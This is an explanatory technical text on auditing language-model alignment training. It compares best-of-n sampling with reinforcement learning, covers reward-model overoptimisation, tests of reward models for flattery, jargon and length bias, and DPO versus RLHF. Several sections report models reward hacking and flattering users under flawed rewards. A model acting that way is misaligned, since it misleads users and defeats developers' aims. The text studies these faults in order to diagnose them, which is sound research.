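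KL divergence from the base model is the obvious measure for comparing the two methods, since the training objective penalises it, but it has two drawbacks. The first is that KL grows so slowly with n in best-of-n sampling that an auditor would need about 1.3 billion draws per prompt to reach 20 nats. The second is that training can increase KL without further optimising the reward, by changing the model a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, such as its punctuation.

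Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed how much the choice of optimisation method matters. They studied when a rising score stops reflecting rising quality. Having humans judge every response would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward, an imperfect measure of quality. Most experiments optimised the responses of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against this proxy, using either best-of-n or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

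With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the researchers found that these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and depend on the proxy reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose that formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats from the base model.

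Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, but reinforcement learning initially needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. An auditor should therefore match the methods on proxy reward, by finding the n at which best-of-n responses have the same average score as the trained model's. One pool of N responses per prompt is enough to try every n up to N. If the auditor ranks the pool from lowest score to highest, the response in position k is the best of n randomly chosen members with probability C(k−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(i, j) is the number of ways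 to choose j items from i. If best-of-n scores below the trained model even at the largest n the auditor has the compute to sample, an earlier checkpoint from the training run may match.

### Where overoptimisation comes from

The fall in gold reward under best-of-n is strong evidence that overoptimisation doesn't require a training fault, because best-of-n doesn't train the language model. Other results from the same experiments also suggest that the reward model is responsible. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward fell more slowly. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one barely changed the gap between proxy and gold scores.

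The shape of the curve also helps to identify the kind of error. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but the gold reward would still rise by a fixed fraction of each point gained in proxy score and would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

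Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Without one, the target puts all its probability on the response with the highest proxy score, and the runs ended long before reaching it. The gold reward therefore peaked partway to a bad target. Similarly, beam search produced decent translations because it failed to find the empty ones that its model scored highest. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping the run earlier and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

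Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

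They first derived a limit from a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in gold reward can be at most

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of that many draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ·√(2·log(2pM)) above the mean. A policy can't reliably do better than that, because it knows nothing about responses outside the comparisons. The KL budget imposes a limit of the same form. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of the bound, so the gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K). Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation has no more information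 to draw on.

The square root of log M grows very slowly with data, rising by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. In the experiments, a fit proportional to this square root explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward for the smallest proxy under best-of-n, compared with 99.0% for one proportional to log M and only 57% for one proportional to M itself. The results for the smallest proxy therefore hardly distinguish the square root from log M, though the larger proxies favoured the square root more clearly.

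Aouad and colleagues found nearly the same fit when they replaced best-of-n with what they describe as an idealised form of reinforcement learning. They weighted each of the 8,192 responses in proportion to exp(r(y)/β) and computed the weighted average gold reward. This approximates the target distribution directly, without training a policy, which helps separate the causes because a limit that appears in the target itself can't come from the learning algorithm. However, their results don't show what training adds, and Gao and colleagues' PPO runs remain the better evidence for that.

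The two studies are good evidence that errors in the reward model cause most overoptimisation, regardless of the optimisation method. But both measured average gold reward, which can hide a serious fault that appears in one response out of a hundred. Both also used a reward model to judge the responses. If the gold and proxy models both scored flattery too highly, more flattery would have counted as an improvement.

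### Best-of-n has a slightly different target

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten changes the target but leaves best-of-n exactly as it was.

This can mislead the auditor. If the sound reward from the example gave a correction 0.1 points instead of 2, best-of-4 would still cut agreement to 1.9%, but the target with β = 1 would agree 28% of the time. A model trained perfectly toward this target would look like a training failure compared with best-of-4. To reduce agreement, its developers would need to lower β or enlarge the differences between scores.

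With continuous scores, best-of-n matches the target distribution exactly only if log u rises linearly with the reward, because best-of-n weights a response by uⁿ⁻¹ and the target weights it by exp(r/β). Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this requires the probability of a score of at most l to be exp((l − b)/(β(n−1))) up to some maximum score b. Scores must therefore cluster near the maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions about the text and the reward, that the difference per token approaches zero as responses grow longer. But n has to grow exponentially with length, and at 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response would take 485 million draws.

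The mismatch may be small once the two methods have the same KL. In simulations with random distributions and rewards, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports a divergence between them of at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 possible outputs. With fewer than ten outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats. Real reward models may not behave like random ones, so an auditor who knows β should also reweight the pool by exp(r(y)/β), as Aouad and colleagues did. Alternatively, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Best-of-Poisson, a sampling method that nearly matches the target without training.

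### Some faults are too rare for best-of-n to find

Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws, so it can raise that response's probability at most n-fold. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In an earlier example, high-reward responses that the base model gives once in 100,000 samples made up almost all of the target. Best-of-1,000 would return one about 1% of the time. If the response were a bizarre phrase that the reward model scored too highly, it would seem to appear only after reinforcement learning, and the auditor would wrongly blame the algorithm even though it had matched the target.

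The pool probably lacks the response as well, so reweighting it doesn't help. The auditor should instead use the reward model to score faulty responses from the trained model. If these score higher than good responses to the same prompts, the reward is at fault, even though best-of-n never found them.

Different learning algorithms also exploit different flaws in the same reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared A2C, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, with GRPO, which judges each response against others to the same prompt. On the small model Gemma2-2B, A2C produced clear reward hacking and GRPO produced only a mild version late in training. On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO produced sustained hacking and A2C produced none. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three algorithms on a deliberately exploitable reward and found that their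 ranking by robustness changed between models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. A fault can depend on both the reward and the algorithm. Changing either might then remove it, so the question of which one caused it has no single answer.

### Best-of-n can exploit the reward model too

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested best-of-n on problems with known answers, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a publicly available reward model. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. When the researchers lowered the scores of responses that looked unlike the model's typical ones, mathematics accuracy at n = 512 rose to 81.1%. That fits Gao and colleagues' explanation that reward models fail on unfamiliar responses.

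Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how more draws can make the result worse. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers one with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The highest of n scores from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus σ·√(2·log n). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, correct answers win when n is small and wrong ones win when n is large. The two are about level at

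n = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) ).

When the means differ by 1 and σ₁ = 1, the crossover comes near n = 3,000 if σ₂ = 1.25 and near n = 7 if σ₂ = 1.5. Noise in the ratings can also make the decline start early. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16 when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

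*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of sampling methods. In the analysis by Yano and colleagues, however, accuracy can also improve steadily, decline steadily, or dip and then recover, depending on the average scores and the upper tails. A fault that appears only at n = 512 reveals an error in the reward model, but the actual training run may never have reached that error. This is another reason to match proxy scores and plot the whole curve.

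A bad best-of-n result also leaves open whether some other method could have used the same reward well. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on how far best-of-n falls short of a better model in true reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

C/n + ε·√n.

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses, and C measures how rare the better model's responses are under the base model. The term C/n shrinks because more draws make a good response more likely to appear. The term ε·√n grows because best-of-n can make an inaccurately scored response up to n times as common, which multiplies the mean squared error by as much as n.

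Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall can be as large as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method reduces it to about ε. If ε is 0.001 and C is close to 1, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues achieve the better rate with a method that penalises large departures from the base model more heavily than KL does. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. Best-of-n matches this rate only under the stricter condition that no response is far more likely under the better model than under the base model.

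Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, think this verdict is too harsh. Raters usually compare responses rather than score them, so a numerical "true reward" may be an artificial standard. Sriraman and Block instead judge a method by how often its responses beat the base model's, and a reward model by how often it picks the wrong winner from a pair. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Win rate seems the better standard for a chat assistant, where nobody knows the true reward. It works less well when a rare response could do great harm, because a disastrous loss counts the same as a narrow one.

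Sriraman and Block agree that a large n still leads to reward hacking. As a remedy, they propose that the sampler pick at random from the top 1/m of the pool, say the top ten of 1,000, instead of returning the single best response. Extra draws then make the cut-off more accurate without selecting ever more extreme scores. An auditor can use this as a second control. If a fault appears with the best of 1,000 but not with a random pick from the top ten, it comes from selecting the very highest scores.

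The table applies if the auditor has matched the two methods on proxy reward where possible and knows how often the base model shows the fault.

| Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning | What the auditor may conclude | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault more common than in the base model | Similar rate | The reward encourages the fault, so better training won't remove it | Whether the fault grows with n |
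| Fault about as common as in the base model | Similar rate | The reward fails to discourage the fault | Whether a larger n reduces it |
| Fault rare | Fault common | Training is the main suspect | How the reward model scores the faulty responses; whether β is too large for the differences between scores; whether another algorithm gives the same result |
| Fault common at matched scores | Fault rare | The reward is flawed and training has not brought out the flaw | Whether longer training brings it out |
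| Fault common only at large n | Fault rare | The reward has errors that this run did not reach | How much further developers plan to optimise |
| Fault rare | Fault rare | Neither method shows the fault at this strength | Stronger optimisation and a wider range of prompts |

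## Testing the reward model directly

When best-of-n sampling suggests that the reward model is at fault, researchers can examine it without training a model on its scores. A reward model scores any text, so they can write responses that might expose a flaw and check the scores.

A training target can be wrong because the raters prefer the wrong thing (rater error) or because the reward model predicts their preferences badly (reward-model error). The flawed reward in the earlier example scored correction and agreement the same. If the raters liked both answers equally, developers need better instructions or different raters. If the raters clearly preferred the correction and the reward model failed to learn this, developers can keep the same raters but need to train the reward model on more comparisons or better-chosen ones.

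### Pairs that differ in one feature

A reward model may give long answers high scores because they often contain more information or because they are long. Researchers can test this by padding an answer without adding information and comparing the two scores. They can run similar tests for formatting, confident tone or agreement with the user.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features this way: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of it. Rewriting can change other things too, so they had the model rewrite the result again without the feature and compared the two rewrites. Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of comparisons, scored the pairs. Three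 people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually preferred it too, and the models disagreed with the majority vote on only 12.6% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. Some disagreement is noise, since raters in early RLHF projects disagreed with one another about 30% of the time. But purely random votes would produce a disagreement rate of 50%, so a higher rate suggests that people and reward models tend to have opposite preferences. The models' preference for lists therefore comes largely from people, while their preference for jargon and vagueness is mostly reward-model error.

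Averages can hide disagreements on individual pairs, so it is important to compare both. In the pairs that tested agreement with the user, the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did overall, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs.

The reward models' preference for jargon may have come from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons and found that when only one response contained jargon, raters preferred that response 54.4% of the time. Answers with jargon may also have been more expert, so the original raters may have been rewarding expertise. The reward models turned this slight tilt into a preference for jargon that the new raters did not share when jargon was added to an otherwise similar answer.

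More comparisons of the same kind might not have helped, because jargon and expertise would still have appeared together. The researchers instead made new training pairs in which the worse response exaggerated the feature. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already rewarded lists about as much as people favored them, and the new training reduced that reward.

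### Separating rater error from reward-model error

New human ratings show whether the reward model matches people, but people can also be wrong. To check the raters, researchers need an ideal scorer, meaning any source of judgement they trust more than the raters, such as a program that checks the answer or an expert with time to look things up. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on overoptimisation, the gold reward model was both the rater and the standard of quality, so rater error was impossible and all errors in the proxy scores were reward-model error.

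The table covers pairs for which an ideal scorer has established the better response.

| New raters choose | Reward model chooses | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response | Worse response | Reward-model error | Collect comparisons that isolate the feature, or try a larger reward model |
| Worse response | Worse response | Rater error, which the reward model has learned | Change the instructions, use experts or add automatic checks |
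| Worse response | Better response | Rater error, which the reward model has not learned | Fix the ratings before collecting more |
| Better response | Better response | None on this pair | Test other features |

The third row covers cases where the reward model is right and its raters are wrong. This can happen, for instance, when the language model it was built from had already learned the correct answer. More ratings from the same people could then make the reward model worse.

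The new raters may also judge responses differently from the people who labelled the training data. If the new raters choose the better response but the original labels for similar pairs favour the worse one, the reward model may have learned exactly what the original raters taught it. Researchers should therefore check the original labels before concluding that the reward model learned them badly.

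Researchers can also train a second reward model on more comparisons from the same raters, or train a larger one on the same comparisons. If the mistakes become rarer, they probably came from reward-model error. If the reward model increasingly agrees with its raters but still makes the same mistakes by the ideal scorer's standard, the mistakes come from the raters.

An ideal scorer can also rule out the base model as the cause. Researchers can let it choose from the same best-of-n pool as the reward model. If it finds good responses that the reward model passed over, the base model could produce them and the reward model is at fault. If it finds none, a better reward model would not have helped with that pool.

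### Benchmarks with known right answers

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item contains a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it gives the better response a higher score. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

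*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. On most items the reward model has to rate one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The right answers come from several sources, including programs that check whether a response follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", and pairs of language models that have to agree on whether a response is factually accurate. The best reward model in the published results averaged 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, where most of the other leading models scored between 35% and 55%.

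One part of the benchmark uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers has to exceed the spread among the right ones. Unlike plain accuracy, this test depends on the size of score differences, which also affects the training target. With β = 0.5, a reward model that scored "red" two points above "green" would define a target in which the ratio of red's probability to green's was about 55 times the ratio in the base model.

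Malik and colleagues also trained reward models of different sizes. Their best 70-billion-parameter model averaged 76.1%, and their best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.8%. The larger model did better on factual accuracy (81.3% against 74.3%) and mathematics (69.9% against 61.7%), but slightly worse on precise instructions (41.9% against 44.4%). The smaller model's size probably explains some of its errors on facts and mathematics. Its errors on precise instructions seem to have another cause, perhaps too few training comparisons in which one response was preferred because it followed the instruction.

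To see whether the benchmark predicts practical results, the researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance. They then trained a language model with PPO against 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores identified the poor reward models, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% gave results similar to one another. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results, mainly when they had been built from a different base model than the language model being trained. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that training against an accurate reward model can still work poorly. A benchmark score is therefore better evidence about best-of-n sampling than about the outcome of training.

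### Searching for the highest-scoring outputs

Searching through possible outputs can reveal faults that matched pairs and benchmarks miss because nobody thought to test for them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and each one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

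Two reward models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different words, one to variations of "love" and the other to "freedom". The lowest-scoring answers included slurs, violent words and fragments of computer code, as well as ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data. If so, the raters may have judged every pair correctly while the reward models learned to penalise the words themselves.

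The researchers also compared the reward models with 1.8 million choices that volunteers had made on a website between pairs of things, people and concepts. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between the volunteers and a reward model, and 0.55 between two reward models. The volunteers don't represent the public and were answering a slightly different question, so a modest correlation proves little. Some gaps on individual items are more worrying, such as the one for "Black people", which the volunteers ranked around 200th among about 7,500 items and the reward models ranked 6,591st on average.

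There are too many longer answers to score them all, so the researchers used a guided search. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary string, uses the reward model's gradients to find promising token swaps, tries them, and repeats. For one small Gemma-based reward model, "LOVE" scored about 4.6, while the same word between the asterisks that mark bold text scored 9.0. With β = 1, this difference would multiply the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by nearly 90. Many of the other high-scoring strings were ungrammatical.

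In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical comparisons with identical settings. The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". Identical ratings can't explain this difference, which was already present in the language models' word probabilities before reward training. The base model can therefore affect the target through both π0 and the reward.

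The researchers also varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models shrank as the data grew, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially. Even then, reward models built on Qwen, a third family of language models, still differed from the other two. The part of the difference that shrank was an error that more comparisons could correct. Correcting the rest might take still more comparisons, or ones that bear directly on these values.

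### Looking inside the reward model

A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final internal state. That state is the sum of contributions from every layer, so researchers can split a score exactly into each component's contribution. Nadaf (2026) did this in *reward-lens* for two 8-billion-parameter reward models and found that components in the last few layers usually contributed most.

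Nadaf then tested the causal effect of each of a model's 64 components by replacing its activity on the better response with its activity on the worse one and measuring the change in the score. On one pair, replacing the activity of the component with the largest contribution, 5.6 points, had almost no effect, while doing the same to a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Later layers depend on the early ones, and other components can make up for a change in a late one. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for the other. Nadaf tested only one pair in each of three categories, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a component's contribution is clearly a poor guide to what would happen without it.

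He also looked for directions in the internal state that correspond to concepts, and shifted the state along them. In one reward model, shifting toward "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and shifting toward "hedging" raised it by 0.71. It would be odd for both concepts to raise the score, so the two directions probably share something else that raises it. Neither result therefore shows that the reward model is biased toward the concept its direction is named after.

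Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal state as a combination of a few features that people can often interpret, may give more specific results. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features in an existing reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so that researchers can trace each score to a small number of features. This need not make the reward model much less accurate. Llama-SARM-4B, which has this design, scored 73.8% on RewardBench 2, slightly more than a conventional reward model with twice as many parameters.

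Researchers can use matched pairs to test what such methods suggest. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs, checked them against altered responses, and arrived at six suspected biases. Further training on examples targeting these biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks.

### From a bad score to a fault in the trained model

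If a reward model overrates a response that the base model almost never produces, the error may never affect the trained model. For example, a strange string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the base model, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. With β = 0.1, it would have to score about 13.8 points more than ordinary responses to take up a sizeable share of the target. Before worrying about a string found by a search, researchers should compute its probability under the base model and multiply it by exp(r/β).

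Even if the target contains the fault, training may stop before the fault shows up in the model's behavior. To check, researchers can save copies of the model during training, sample responses to the training prompts from each copy, and have people rate the responses that the reward model scores highest. If the fault appears only in later copies, it limits how long developers can train on this reward. If it never appears, a longer run on the same reward may still produce it.

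The average size of a bias can also mislead researchers about its effect on the target. Suppose β = 0.5, half of the base model's responses contain lists, and the reward model scores every list 0.1 points too high. The average error is 0.05 points, and the share of responses with lists rises from 50% in the base model to 55% in the target. Now suppose the reward model's only error is to score responses containing a bizarre phrase 6 points too high, and the phrase appears in one of the base model's responses out of 10,000. The average error is 0.0006 points, but responses with the phrase make up 94% of the target. Since a small random sample would probably miss the phrase, researchers should score a much larger sample, read the highest-scoring responses and run an output search.

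Good results on test pairs can be equally misleading, especially after a repair. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) proved that no score on a fixed set of test responses can show whether removing a bias from a reward model has worked. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, repair, test responses and true reward, but different base models. Every test score is identical across the four cases because none depends on the base model, but the effects on the trained model differ. The repair succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and makes the responses worse by overcorrecting in the fourth.

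In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the reward model that had scored highest on RewardBench 2, with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the base model's level, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers think the pressure to write long answers turned into pressure to sound confident. The rise in confidence is small, though, and a penalty this strong may have harmed accuracy in other ways.

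They also rechecked a published correction for length bias on five reward models. When they pooled all prompts from one test set, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, four of the corrected models favoured shorter answers, and in three of these the bias was stronger than before the correction. The pooled figure did not reveal this failure, which matters because the target compares only responses to the same prompt.

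Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, on at least two base models from different families. Researchers should measure the quality of the resulting responses, as well as their length, confidence and agreement with the user, even if the repair targeted only one of these. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of such repairs, and none reported enough to show that a repair had worked without side effects.

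## Changing the training algorithm while the target stays fixed

Developers can test whether training is at fault by changing only the algorithm and keeping the prompts, the reward, the base model and β the same. Both runs then have the same target, so if one trained model flatters users and the other doesn't, at least one of them has missed it.

The model with the higher training objective J is closer to the target, and dividing the difference in J by β gives how much closer it is in nats. PPO's results can vary a lot between runs, so developers should repeat each run several times. If both models show the fault, the target may contain it, or both algorithms may have failed in the same way.

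The hard part is keeping the target the same. Two algorithms can share an objective on paper and still aim at different distributions.

### Why DPO has the same target on paper

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model directly on raters' comparisons. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The derivation starts from the earlier formula that recovers a reward from its target:

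r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z.

Under the usual assumption about raters, the probability that they prefer response A to response B depends only on r(A) − r(B). The term β·log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β·log(π*(A)/π0(A)) − β·log(π*(B)/π0(B)) ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). DPO puts the trained model π in place of π* and adjusts its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers fit an ordinary reward model in the same way, except that here β·log(π(y)/π0(y)), the "implicit reward", replaces the reward model's score.

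Suppose the comparisons are unlimited and cover every response, the raters follow the assumed rule, and the model can represent any distribution. The best fit then recovers the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and the trained model equals π*.

### When the model cannot represent the target

Real language models generally can't represent every distribution. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses. Each divergence is between the raters' true choice probability and the one the model implies, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*), which doesn't depend on how often each pair appears.

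Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a base model that gives each a probability of one third. The trained model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e⁻ᶿ for the best response, eᶿ for the middle one and 1 for the worst. Raising the middle response's probability relative to the worst response's therefore lowers the best response's relative probability by the same factor.

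If nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO increases θ to match the raters' preference for the middle one, and the best response loses probability as a side effect. The results for β = 1 are:

| Model | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward | KL(model‖target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
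| Reinforcement learning, optimum | 0.664 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 1.42 | 0.15 |
| DPO, best against middle only | 0.507 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all pairs | 0.481 | 0.205 | 0.314 | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| DPO, middle against worst only | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

In the last row, DPO has made the model worse than it was before training. Reinforcement learning can't do this at its optimum if the reward is accurate. The base model is one of the available options and has zero penalty, so the best available model's J, and therefore its average reward, must be at least as high as the base model's.

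DPO can fail here even when the data is plentiful and free of noise and the optimiser works well. Collecting more comparisons between the middle and worst responses wouldn't help, but comparing the best response with the middle one would.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers account for the preferences that the model can't represent, so those preferences no longer distort its parameters. A constraint limits the numbers to adjustments that wouldn't change the outcome of reinforcement learning, at least while the model stays close to the base model.

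The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general collection of comparisons and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The base model answered 25.4% correctly, DPO raised this to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. When the training comparisons came from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between the two methods was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%.

They also ran an ablation with smaller models, varying how many parameters training could change while keeping the data and training settings fixed. AuxDPO did much better than DPO when training could change only the last layer or a small add-on to it. That fits the theory, since those models can represent the fewest distributions. The 12-point gain on MMLU-Pro is harder to interpret because it came from training all the parameters. The added numbers may have helped in another way, such as by reducing overfitting, and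 exam accuracy doesn't measure distance from the target.

### Does DPO need a good base model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give a different account of where the equivalence breaks. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the target satisfies

log(π*(w)/π*(l)) = log(π0(w)/π0(l)) + (r(w) − r(l))/β.

If the base model favours the rejected response strongly enough, so does the target. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the target favours the preferred response in every training pair. Otherwise, they say, DPO keeps pushing toward the preferred response while RLHF stops at the target.

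This condition doesn't seem to separate the two methods. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the target favours. DPO widens the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards without limit when each pair has one fixed winner. Suppose raters would choose response w over response l 73% of the time. If the data contains many judgements of this pair, 27% of them for l, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1, as the target requires. If the data contains a single judgement, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, even when the target favours w. An ordinary reward model fitted to single judgements has the same problem in principle. Gopalan and colleagues avoid it in their proof by using the true choice probabilities.

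The condition describes how much of the base model's preferences the target keeps. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of training pairs violated it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, but the reward shifted the log ratio by only 0.20 nats on average, while the base model's log ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69. Differences that large probably come mostly from length and wording, since each extra token lowers a response's probability. Chance alone would produce a violation rate of roughly half. A target that favours one exact string over another may still give good answers most of the time.

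Their experiment with damaged base models is better evidence that DPO depends on its starting point. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it on the remaining comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 15.5% to 17.2%, while their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), scored 24.3% to 27.6%. With an undamaged base model and a different AI judge, DPO had scored 25.1% and CPO 26.6%.

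CPO adds a term to the training objective that favours the preferred responses, so its target differs from DPO's. The comparison therefore can't show how much of DPO's poor result was approximation error. Running PPO from the same damaged base models would have helped to show this.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) describes PPO as sensitive to errors in the reward model and DPO as sensitive to a wrongly specified reference policy (π0 in the formula). The reference policy can be wrongly specified when the responses in the comparisons came from other models. If PPO produces a fault and DPO doesn't, PPO may have exploited an error in a reward model that DPO never used. For a fairer comparison, developers can label DPO's training pairs with the reward model's choice probabilities instead of a single winner.

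### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, although these methods have no explicit reward model. Yang and colleagues cite other 2024 work in which DPO's implicit rewards grew toward infinity and even the preferred responses often ended up with almost no probability.

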